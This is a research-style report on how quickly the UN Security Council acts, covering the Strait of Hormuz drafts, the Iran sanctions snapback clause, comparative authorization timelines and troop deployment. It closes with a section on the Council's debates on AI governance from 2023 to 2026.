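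Bahrain's foreign minister, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, said that the failure to adopt the resolution sent "the wrong signal" about threats to international waterways. An abstention by China, one of the countries Iran counted as friendly, might have worried Tehran more than another demand from its enemies. Russia, however, argued that the resolution would have wrecked any chance of negotiations. The ceasefire that night does not show who was right, because it followed an American threat and weeks of mediation as well as the veto.

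### Further drafts

The truce did not reopen the strait. According to Iran, the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. The United Arab Emirates came under missile and drone attack on 4 May. Iran denied responsibility, and the Council met privately about the attacks two days after they occurred.

On 7 May Bahrain and the United States presented a new draft. It returned to binding language, under which the Council "decides" that Iran must stop attacking and threatening merchant ships. Iran would also have to say where it had laid mines and remove them. The draft called for an end to the tolls Iran had started charging ships and supported a UN humanitarian corridor through the strait. Iran's ambassador called the text "deeply flawed" and said the answer was to end the war and lift the American blockade.

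By 13 May more than 110 countries had co-sponsored the draft, according to The National (2026), but Russia and China still resisted it. Dawn's *US, Bahrain float UNSC resolution on Hormuz* (2026) had reported no indication of when a vote would be held, and the sponsors seem never to have called one. The General Assembly held no veto debate about the strait after the one in April. The draft therefore appears to have met a "pocket veto". Broad co-sponsorship had helped resolution 2817 pass in March, but it did not get this draft adopted.

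Other UN bodies could still take a position. On 10 July the governing council of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed that countries should reject Iran's attempt to claim sovereignty over the strait, as gCaptain's *Countries Must Reject Iran Efforts to Control Hormuz, UN Agency Document Says* (2026) reported. Two weeks later Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the situation was "getting out of control", according to Arab News' *Hormuz, Red Sea crises pull Middle East into ‘widening circle of confrontation,’* (2026).

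The Security Council could still agree on monitoring a different waterway. In resolution 2826 it extended by six months the Secretary-General's monthly reports on attacks in the Red Sea by the Houthis, a Yemeni movement allied with Iran. The resolution contained no request for ships. The vote was again 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining (UN, 2026).

In September France tried again, this time with the United States. *France mulls new UN Security Council resolution on Hormuz, diplomats say* (Irish, 2026) reported that diplomats hoped to win over China and Russia by separating the safety of shipping from the wider dispute with Iran. Oil prices were rising sharply, and a Houthi advance also threatened the entrance to the Red Sea. But China and Russia had vetoed an American draft on monitoring Iran sanctions only days earlier.

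The first reports described a resolution that would set up an international mission. According to The New Indian Express' *France working on UN resolution for Strait of Hormuz navigation* (2026), by 25 September a diplomat described a text that would reaffirm freedom of navigation, recall the law of the sea and support "peaceful initiatives" for safe passage. Meanwhile, Iran offered to reopen the strait within seven days if the United States met its conditions, but Trump rejected the plan.

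The French draft does not appear to have reached a vote by early December. On 3 December Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, was still blaming the disruption on the American blockade, which he called an act of aggression, according to *Iran’s UN envoy says Persian Gulf security cannot be ensured at expense* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

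## Iran sanctions, 2015 to 2026: a penalty agreed ten years in advance

The American draft that China and Russia vetoed in September 2026 would have extended the mandate of a panel of experts meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Neither country had been able to veto the return of those sanctions a year earlier, because the Council had agreed to the terms in July 2015, in resolution 2231. If a party to the Iran nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This clause, known as "snapback", is a working example of advance authorization, which is permission, agreed before a crisis, for a measure that takes effect when a stated condition is met.

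### How the clause reversed the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions that together told Iran to stop enriching uranium and restricted its trade in arms and nuclear technology. China and Russia voted for all six. On 14 July 2015 the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with Iran. Iran would give up two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98 percent of its enriched uranium. In return, the UN sanctions would end. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously six days later. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints the resolution, which sets out the clause in four steps:

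1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Council members have ten days to submit a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If none does, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the draft fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

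The state that gave notice could stop the process by telling the Council that the problem had been resolved. The JCPOA also had its own dispute procedure, lasting up to 35 days, for use before a state went to the Council.

Governments that want sanctions normally need nine votes and no veto. This clause put that requirement on the governments that wanted to keep sanctions off Iran. Britain, France and the United States could each veto continued relief. Russia and China could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning, because it would only defeat the draft resolution keeping sanctions lifted.

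### Why Russia and China agreed

The United States wanted the clause because of Syria. Samantha Power, its ambassador, said in May 2015 that sanctions on Iran would return in a way that "doesn't require Russian and Chinese support", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015). Russia and China disliked automatic penalties. Like Iran, they also worried that a Republican president elected in 2016 might act alone to bring the sanctions back. The final text did little to ease that fear, since it allowed any one participant to give notice.

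But Russia and China got a good deal in return. The sanctions ended, and on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, the snapback clause would lapse and the Council would stop considering the issue. Another paragraph stated that the deal set no precedent for other countries. Both countries had also already voted for the sanctions that snapback would restore. China wanted the agreement for its own reasons, and according to Brookings' *The China factor in Russian support for the Iran deal*, this probably decided the matter for Russia, which stood to lose from more Iranian oil and gas on the market.

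Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, gave another reason in October 2025. He called the clause a "legal trap" and said that if Iran accepted it, "we had no grounds to object", according to Iran International's *Russia says Iran erred by agreeing to nuclear deal sanctions 'trap'* (2025). At an earlier news conference, published by Iran Watch (2025), he said Iran had agreed because it was sure it would never break the deal. Mohammad Javad Zarif, who negotiated for Iran, replied that the clause had replaced a "very bad plan" from Russia and France, according to Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025). The sanctions had returned by then, and each man had reason to blame the other. Lavrov's point about consent is still plausible, since Russia and China also accepted measures on East Timor and Syria's chemical weapons once the government concerned had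 agreed to them.

### August 2020: notice from a country that had left

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. In 2020 his administration tried to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October. On 14 August its draft resolution got two votes in favor and two against, with eleven abstentions. Six days later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council that Iran was in breach and said that nearly all the old sanctions would be back in 30 days.

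The United States relied on paragraph 10 of resolution 2231, which names it among the "JCPOA participants" and which the Council had never amended. Britain, France and Germany answered that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left. Their reading was more sensible, because the clause existed to enforce a deal that Washington had abandoned. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to its president to reject the notification, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Only the Dominican Republic sided with the United States.

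Indonesia held the presidency that month. Its ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, said on 25 August that he was "not in the position to take further action", and no vote followed. When the 30 days ran out, the United States declared the sanctions restored, but they stayed lifted. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to the Council that the sanctions' status was uncertain and that he would do nothing to implement them, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions* recounts.

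The clause was therefore less automatic than it looked. The Council's president had to accept the notification as valid, and UN officials had to revive the sanctions machinery. Resolution 2231 did not specify who would decide whether a state still counted as a participant.

### August 2025: thirty days to sanctions

After the American withdrawal, Iran gradually broke the deal's limits. It enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, above the permitted 3.67 percent and close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its separate duty to cooperate with inspectors. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

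Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and could still give notice, but they had to act before the clause lapsed on 18 October. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) adds that they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October. As president, Russia's ambassador could have refused to act on their notification, as Indonesia's ambassador had done with an earlier one in 2020.

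| Date in 2025 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 0 | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
| 8 September | 11 | South Korea, as president, puts the required draft in blue |
| 10 September | 13 | The IAEA announces an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections |
| 19 September | 22 | The draft to keep sanctions lifted fails (4–9–2) |
| 26 September | 29 | A Chinese and Russian draft to delay the process by six months fails (4–9–2) |
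| 27 September | 30 | Sanctions return at 8 p.m. in New York, which is midnight GMT on 28 September |

The notification cited Iran's stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. The three governments had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran's agreement with the IAEA did not satisfy them, because it set no deadlines and nobody could check Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

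Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts. Guyana and South Korea abstained both times, and the other nine members voted against. According to Security Council Report, Western members opposed the Chinese and Russian draft because it required nothing from Iran in exchange for the delay.

The draft to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. But the clause still decided the result, because if the nine members who voted against the draft had proposed sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had just enough votes, and China and Russia could have vetoed the proposal.

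The 30 days came after a much longer wait. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and the three governments started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it. They held off on the penalty for more than five years while they and others tried to save the deal. They also had reason to fear the consequences of using it, because Iranian officials warned that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The clause cut the time needed for negotiating and voting in New York, but the three governments still had to decide to use it.

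### A dispute over whether the sanctions exist

China, Iran and Russia called the European notification "null and void". They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to give notice by siding with the United States and keeping some sanctions of their own, and had not completed the dispute procedure first.

The second objection has some basis, because the JCPOA puts the dispute procedure before a complaint to the Council. But resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use that procedure, and the 30 days start when a participant gives notice. No clause in the resolution removes the right to give notice from a participant that has failed to keep its own promises. In 2020 Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that snapback "can be triggered by a country which is a participant of the JCPOA", and Britain, France and Germany were participants.

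This time UN officials treated the sanctions as restored and put the old sanctions list back online. Russia and China say that no sanctions returned and resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. According to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Council meeting on 9 June 2026, Russia objected even to holding the meeting. Russia could not veto a procedural matter, and the Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two.

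Russia and China had more success in the sanctions committee, which is named after resolution 1737. The Council's sanctions committees work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. By June 2026 the two countries had prevented the committee from adopting its quarterly report, updating its list of sanctioned entities and appointing eight experts to its panel. The committee also had no permanent chair. The dispute also affected the Council's other sanctions committees, because European members would not agree on who should chair them unless the agreement covered the Iran committee too.

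The panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed extending it for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the proposal, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported. The panel had no members when the vetoes ended it, because the committee had approved none since the panel's return in 2025. Russia and China could end the panel because snapback had restored it along with its expiry date, and renewing it took an ordinary resolution, which either could veto. Russia had used the same kind of deadline to close the aid crossings into Syria.

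After the vote, the American delegation said it would focus on getting a chair appointed for the committee and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Western governments could also monitor the sanctions themselves, as they did for North Korea after a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN panel monitoring sanctions on that country. They can publish evidence, but Russia and China can dismiss it as partisan more easily than they could dismiss a UN panel's findings.

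The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and restrict missile development. Every UN member is legally bound to apply them. The United States says Russia has broken them by acquiring Iranian missiles and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Because no panel is at work, the UN has no independent experts to investigate such claims.

The sanctions did not bring inspectors back either. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after the sanctions returned, and in June 2026 the IAEA still had no access to Iran's highly enriched uranium, including, by its last estimate, 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. It is hard to tell how much economic pressure the UN measures added, because the United States had already reimposed its own comprehensive sanctions in 2018.

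### The design choices

Any advance authorization has to settle the same questions that the negotiators faced in 2015.

| Choice | In resolution 2231 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the trigger | Any state taking part in the deal | Opponents could not stop the Europeans, but the text was unclear about a state that had left |
| What evidence is needed | The notifying state's belief that a breach is significant | No inquiry could hold up the process, but China and Russia rejected the complaint |
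| Deadline | 30 days, after a dispute procedure of up to 35 | The process ended on time and left a month for talks |
| Default outcome | Sanctions return unless the Council votes otherwise | China and Russia could not block them |
| Expiry date | Ten years | The clause was easier to accept, but the Europeans had to use it or lose it |
| Who enforces | National governments, helped by a committee and an expert panel | China and Russia stalled the committee and the panel |

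The negotiators could have required a finding by the IAEA before anyone gave notice, which would have made the complaint harder to dismiss as political. But Iran could then have delayed the finding by keeping inspectors out, as it did after June 2025. In resolution 2231, the Council stated only that it intended to "take into account" the opinion of an advisory board.

Enforcement was the weakest part of the design, and some of the damage was avoidable. The resolution could have extended the reversed veto to the panel, so that its experts took office unless the Council voted to reject them and stayed until it voted to dismiss them. Russia and China might have refused such terms in 2015, and no drafting could have made them apply sanctions they consider void.

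Sanctions are also much easier to authorize in advance than force. Governments can apply them through existing customs services and banks, so nobody has to find troops. The Council can lift them if the complaint proves wrong, but it cannot undo a bombing campaign. A permanent member that approved force ten years ahead would give up its veto over a war whose circumstances it could not foresee. Russia and China had been wary of open-ended permission to use force since Libya, and in April 2026 they vetoed a text on the Strait of Hormuz that only encouraged naval escorts.

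## How long authorization takes: the cases compared

The sanctions on Iran returned on a timetable the Council had accepted ten years earlier. In the other cases, its members had to agree after the crisis had begun, and the time this took varied greatly. The table adds four crises known for a quick response: Korea, Kuwait, the September 11 attacks and Libya. All figures are days from the date in the second column. A "meeting" can be public or closed, and brackets give the day of earlier sanctions or similar measures.

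| Case | Day 0 | First meeting | First resolution | Coercive action authorized | Means arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 25 June 1950 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Kuwait | 2 August 1990 | 0 | 0 | 119 (4) | 6 |
| Rwanda | 6 April 1994 | 1 | 15 | 77 (41) | 77, French-led force |
| Kosovo | 28 February 1998 | 31 at most | 31 | 467 (31) | 469 |
| East Timor | 4 September 1999 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| September 11 attacks | 11 September 2001 | 1 | 1 | 100 (17) | 26, in self-defence |
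| Libya | 15 February 2011 | 7 | 11 | 30 (11) | 32 |
| Syria, crackdown | 15 March 2011 | 42 | 396 | Never | – |
| Syria, chemical weapons | 21 August 2013 | 0 | 37 | Never | 41, inspectors |
| Ebola | 8 August 2014 | 41 | 41 | Not sought | Aid already arriving |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 70 | 153 | Not sought | – |
| Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 0 | 3, procedural | Never | – |
| Iran sanctions | 28 August 2025 | 1 | None needed | 30, sanctions | 30 |
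| Strait of Hormuz | 28 February 2026 | 0 | 11 | Vetoed on day 38 | – |

The Council met within a day in nine of the fourteen cases. It authorized force in seven, after between 2 and 467 days, with a median of 77. In five of those seven, the first troops or aircraft went into action within five days of the vote. In the other two, forces were already deployed. American soldiers had reached Saudi Arabia in the first week of the Kuwait crisis, and the United States had been bombing Afghanistan for ten weeks when the Council authorized a force for Kabul.

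### Where each count starts

For an invasion or a terrorist attack, the count starts on the day it happened. For the two epidemics, it starts when WHO declared an emergency, and for the Iran case, with the European notification. For Hormuz, it starts with the war, although Bahrain asked for force only on day 21.

Crises that built up gradually are harder to date. The count for Rwanda starts when attackers shot down the president's plane, though Dallaire had sent his warning 85 days earlier. The count for Kosovo starts with the Serbian police attacks in Drenica that turned a guerrilla campaign into a war. Starting it with NATO's bombing would reduce the time the Council took to authorize a force from 467 days to 78. East Timor's 11 days run from the announcement of the ballot result, but the massacre at Liquica came five months earlier. Ebola's count would rise from 41 days to 180 if it started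 when laboratories confirmed the disease in Guinea.

Some rows of the table therefore make the Council look faster than it was, and differences of a few days between cases mean little. The table is more reliable for the gaps between stages, such as the days from a vote to the arrival of troops, because both dates are on record.

### Four fast cases

**Korea, 1950.** The Soviet Union, which would likely have used its veto, was boycotting the Council because Taiwan's government held China's seat. On the day of the invasion, the Council called on North Korea to withdraw. Two days later it voted for military help, hours after President Harry Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action. The first American ground troops landed on 1 July from Japan, where they were already stationed.

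**Kuwait, 1990.** No permanent member protected Iraq, and even the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, condemned the invasion. On day 23 the Council let navies stop ships to enforce its sanctions. On day 119 it authorized war if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January. Governments used the months before the deadline to try sanctions and diplomacy and to assemble an army in Saudi Arabia. The air campaign began on day 168.

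**September 11, 2001.** The victim was a permanent member, and no government on the Council wanted to defend the attackers. On 12 September the Council recognized the right of self-defence in resolution 1368. On 28 September it ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October without ever asking the Council for authorization. The table's 100 days run from the attacks to resolution 1386, which authorized an international force to help secure Kabul.

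**Libya, 2011.** Muammar Gaddafi had few allies, and his own diplomats at the UN turned against him. The Council imposed sanctions on 26 February. On 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, and five days later, with Gaddafi's troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. French, British and American forces attacked on 19 March from bases and ships within range.

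The Libyan authorization and the one for the French operation in Rwanda each passed with ten votes. Such narrow results are rare. Security Council Report counted only six resolutions with ten votes, and one with nine, in the 23 years to the end of 2013. Those seven include both of these authorizations of force, which suggests that sponsors in a hurry may settle for abstentions they would otherwise spend weeks trying to turn into support.

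Fast responses did not always succeed. The war in Korea lasted three years, and the Council's condemnation of the violence in Rwanda on day 1 had no effect. The slow authorization over Kuwait, by contrast, preceded a campaign that drove Iraq out in six weeks. Intervention can also have drawbacks. In *UN intervention and the duration of international crises*, Beardsley (2012) found that UN military involvement can make the parties feel less urgency about compromising, and that they can use UN diplomacy insincerely, to play for time.

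### Which conflicts reach the agenda

We chose these fourteen cases because they are well known or instructive, so they are not a representative sample. All of them also reached the Council's agenda, which most civil wars never do.

Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council*, followed 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the start of 2017. An episode began when fighting reached 25 deaths in a year, and they measured the time from then until the Council held a formal meeting on it. Just under 30 percent of the episodes reached the agenda. The average wait was just over three years, but the Council took up many conflicts immediately, while others waited more than 27 years. Uganda's civil war took more than ten years to reach the agenda, and the war between northern and southern Sudan took about twenty.

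Binder and Golub used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It can include conflicts that had not reached the agenda by the time they ended or the data stopped. It estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a conflict still off the agenda will reach it at any given moment.

| Factor | Change in the chance of reaching the agenda |
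|---|---|
| One permanent member is an ally of the country | −63%, after about six months |
| Two or more permanent members are allies | About −70% |
| A permanent member borders the country | −80% |
| Permanent members supply more arms | −89% |
| More civilians die | +67% |
| Four or more elected members are allies | +214% |

For arms and deaths, "more" means an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely cases differ. For deaths, this is 212 civilians in a year. The figures for allies, borders and arms come from separate calculations. They overlap because states tend to arm their allies and neighbors, so adding them would be a mistake.

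The permanent members cannot veto the agenda, but their ties to a country delay its appearance on the agenda more than civilian deaths hasten it. They may do this by persuading a government not to ask for a meeting, or by making elected members doubt that a meeting would achieve anything. Binder and Golub found that a country reaches the agenda sooner when it is allied with elected members, perhaps because a small state with a troubled ally wants others to share the burden. Elected members that border the conflict seem to prefer to keep the UN out, though this result weakened in some of the checks.

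In *Selective Attention*, Lundgren and Klamberg (2022) studied which conflicts from 1989 to 2019 the Council discussed at all. The Council discussed 43 of the 84 countries that had an armed conflict in those years. Sudan was on the agenda 244 times, while Sri Lanka's civil war, which was as long and as deadly, was never on it. Like Binder and Golub, they found that deadlier conflicts get more attention. This pattern grew stronger after 2005, when UN members endorsed the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

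The two studies disagree about great-power interests. Binder and Golub treated the five permanent members as a group and found that their ties keep conflicts off the agenda. Lundgren and Klamberg looked at each member separately. By their account, Britain, France and the United States are less likely to involve the Council when their core interests are at stake, but China and Russia are more likely to. Lundgren and Klamberg suggest that the Western powers have more ways to act outside the Council.

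The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether division slows the Council down. In Binder and Golub's data, a wider range of views among the elected members lowers a conflict's chances of reaching the agenda by about 35 percent. Lundgren and Klamberg found that conflicts over which members have opposing interests are more likely to reach it, since one determined government is enough to call for a meeting. Both findings could be right, because Binder and Golub measured how differently members vote in the General Assembly overall, while Lundgren and Klamberg measured members' interests in the particular conflict. Lundgren and Klamberg's finding fits Ukraine and Hormuz, where the Council met immediately and often but still deadlocked.

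Estimates of how much the Council overlooks also depend on what researchers count. The International Peace Institute (2010) reported that in 2008 the Council formally addressed 40 percent of the civil wars under way that year, the first time it had reached that level. Lundgren and Klamberg got about half by counting countries over three decades, and Binder and Golub got less than a third by counting separate bouts of fighting.

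### From the agenda to a decision

Researchers know less about what happens after the first meeting. In *Action or inaction*, Allen and Yuen (2020) built a daily record of the meetings, consultations, resolutions, statements and vetoes for every item on the Council's agenda from 1994 to 2013. Some items stayed on the agenda for years without any action.

Kroeker (2023), in *Where do Peacekeepers go?*, timed this stage for ten conflicts, from the first formal discussion to the first peace operation the Council authorized, whether led by the UN or others. The average was 25.5 months, though two very slow cases, Burundi and the Central African Republic, raise it well above the median of about 11 months. The Council took less than a month for Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, and more than eight years for Burundi.

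Even 11 months is far longer than the median of 77 days for the seven authorizations of force in the table. The comparison is rough, since Kroeker included unarmed missions such as the observers in Syria, but it suggests that authorization comes faster in the famous cases than in the usual ones. Her figures also understate the delay, because she left out conflicts that had never received an authorized operation. These made up 20 of the 42 civil conflicts that reached the agenda after the Cold War.

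Kroeker expected authorization to take longer when Council members argued about what kind of problem they faced than when they merely bargained. The evidence was mixed. Authorization did take longer where Council members and other speakers spoke about equally often, but with ten cases this could easily be chance. The delay could also explain the speaking pattern, since a long wait gives outsiders more time to ask to speak.

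Finke's *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council* distinguishes resolutions that state a position on an urgent threat from those that set up collective action. The second kind needs more preparation because members must settle budgets and mandates and find governments willing to contribute. Bahrain drafted one of each in March 2026, a quick condemnation and a failed request for force.

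Finke also notes that almost 97 percent of individual Council votes are in favor, and argues that a member holding the presidency will not use meeting time on a draft that is heading for a veto. That argument is too strong as a general rule, because Western governments repeatedly brought drafts on Syria to a vote knowing that Russia would block them. But the prospect of a veto does keep other drafts from a vote, as happened with Britain's draft on Ghouta. Any study based on votes or resolutions will miss these "pocket vetoes" and make the Council look more decisive than it is.

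### How long troops take

The quick arrivals in the table all involved a powerful state or a coalition using its own forces. UN peacekeeping missions take much longer.

In 2000 a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi proposed that the UN be able to deploy a traditional peacekeeping mission fully within 30 days of a resolution, and a complex one within 90. The UN has not come close to either target. Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, studied 28 missions that the Council created between 1991 and 2015. They divided each country's contribution into units of 100 soldiers and recorded the month each unit arrived. A unit's median arrival time ranged from one month for the first mission in Somalia to more than a year for the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

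These figures leave out troops that governments promised but never sent, and the few units that arrived more than three years late. They also leave out enlargements of existing missions, so they don't cover the failure to find 5,500 soldiers for Rwanda in May 1994.

Three characteristics of the contributing countries made a clear difference:

- **Money.** The UN pays governments a flat rate, $1,428 per soldier per month at the time of the study. Countries that spent less on each of their own soldiers, and so gained more from this payment, sent troops sooner. A fall of one standard deviation in spending per soldier raised the chance of deployment at any given time by 20 percent.
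- **Refugees.** Countries hosting refugees from the conflict were 65 percent more likely to deploy at any given time.
- **Parliaments.** Where parliament had to approve the deployment, the chance fell by about 26 percent, and the median time rose from four months to six.

Sweden needs parliamentary approval for most such missions, and its troops took more than a year on average to deploy, compared with four months for Norway, whose government can decide alone. The effect of money is less certain, because it varied with how the researchers measured it and was weaker after 2000. Military strength helped only in a mission's first months. Distance made no clear difference, but deployment to large countries was slower, probably because it is difficult to move troops around inside them.

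The UN has tried to shorten these delays by having governments register troops in advance. An early version of this system failed in May 1994, when none of the 19 governments with soldiers on standby for the UN agreed to send any to Rwanda (Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna, *Slow Progress on UN Rapid Deployment*, 2021). Under the current system, which dates from 2015, governments commit to deploying units registered at the highest level within 60 days of a UN request. The UN says eleven units have deployed from this level so far.

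The system is also small. Its rapid level is meant to hold about 4,000 troops and police, but the Council initially authorized an average of almost 10,000 troops for each of the 29 missions that Coleman and colleagues examined. They argue that negotiators chose about 4,000 because governments would accept it, and partly because Dallaire had asked for about 5,000 soldiers in Rwanda.

Missions that deploy their first troops quickly do not deploy the rest any faster. Coleman and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the time a mission took to reach a quarter of its authorized strength and the further time it took to reach three-quarters. Missions created in the 2010s reached the first quarter faster than earlier ones, largely because the UN took over African regional troops who were already there. After that, they filled up more slowly than earlier missions. A partly deployed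 force can be in danger, as in Sierra Leone in May 2000, when rebels took 500 peacekeepers hostage while the UN was still waiting for reinforcements.

Governments have occasionally acted much faster. In 1960 the UN sent 14,000 peacekeepers to the Congo in five weeks, so logistics alone don't explain why later missions were slow.

### What explains the differences

Procedure explains very little of the difference in how long authorization takes. Under much the same rules in 1999, the Council authorized force in East Timor on day 11 but took 467 days to do so in Kosovo. The voting rule does matter, however, as its reversal for the Iran sanctions showed.

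The permanent members' interests explain the deadlocks over Syria, Ukraine and Hormuz. These interests can also speed up a decision, as American interests did over Kuwait and French interests did in Rwanda. They explain less about April 1994, when the United States and Britain opposed a larger force in Rwanda because of its cost and risk. Data on alliances, borders or arms sales do not capture such reluctance.

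That reluctance is part of the shortage of willing states, which best explains the delays after a vote, such as the UN's long search for troops for Rwanda. The shortage can also delay the vote itself, since members hesitate to authorize a mission that nobody has offered to join. It does not explain the delay over Kuwait, where several hundred thousand soldiers were available by November 1990. The Council still gave Iraq another 47 days because governments wanted to show that they had tried everything else. Nor can the shortage explain the failure over Ukraine, since many governments imposed sanctions on their own.

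Poor information mattered mainly at the beginning of a crisis, as in Rwanda and with Ebola. It cannot explain the deadlock over Ukraine, where the members had ample warning, or over Syria, where they received regular reports of the death toll. Better information can bring a crisis to the Council sooner, but it has not persuaded a permanent member to abandon an ally.

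## What the Council has done about AI, 2023 to 2026

The Council has held at least five formal meetings on artificial intelligence since July 2023. None appears to have produced a binding decision, and the permanent members disagree about whether international bodies should regulate AI.

### Three years of debates

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, when it held the presidency. The British diplomat Mungo Woodifield recalled in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, a statement to an informal meeting later that year, that speakers had shared a concern about AI and false information. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a meeting on AI, the signature event of the United States' own presidency. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador,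 James Kariuki, thanked the Americans for their leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

Nine months later, Donald Trump was back in office and the American position had changed. At an open debate that South Korea convened in September 2025, the American representative rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would not harm people. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Britain's deputy prime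 minister, David Lammy, warned that superintelligence was "on the horizon".

On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, issued a statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece. The four promised to keep following what AI meant for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern it, and their statement did not commit the other eleven members. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. Even passing references to technology could be contentious. According to UN News, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years in September 2026, after tense talks that were partly about wording on new technology.

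### The briefing of 23 September 2026

By September 2026, AI had become a subject for heads of government. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022. France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

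Four people from outside government briefed the members. Bengio now co-chaired the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly had created in 2025. The others were the chief executives of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests:

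- **Bengio** wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- **Altman** wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how risky they are, fast reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could warn one another.
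- **Amodei** wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify that states were keeping their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system of notification for incidents that matter to global security.
- **Delangue** suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do. He also warned against stories that frighten the public, and argued that the biggest danger was powerful AI in the hands of only a few companies or countries.

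The companies had said they would slow down if they could. Bengio told the ambassadors that the companies could slow down, and that the race was "the product of choices" they had made themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also called for governments to license the most advanced systems.

All four wanted more disclosure of incidents, and the Council has the legal power to require it. After the September 11 attacks, it ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists. It could similarly order every state to make AI companies report serious incidents, if it first found a threat to the peace and no permanent member vetoed the order.

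The replies of the permanent members made such an order look unlikely.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects centralized international control | Rejects global governance and any pause in development |
| China | Wants an international consensus on governance | Wants AI to be shared by all countries and companies to accept public oversight |
| Russia | Warns that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries | Wants each state to decide its own controls, and talks between governments to proceed by consensus |
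| France | Wants AI to serve peace and the common good | Wants common rules and a global mechanism within the UN |
| Britain | Stresses resilience | Wants safety rules, openness from companies and better preparation for accidents |

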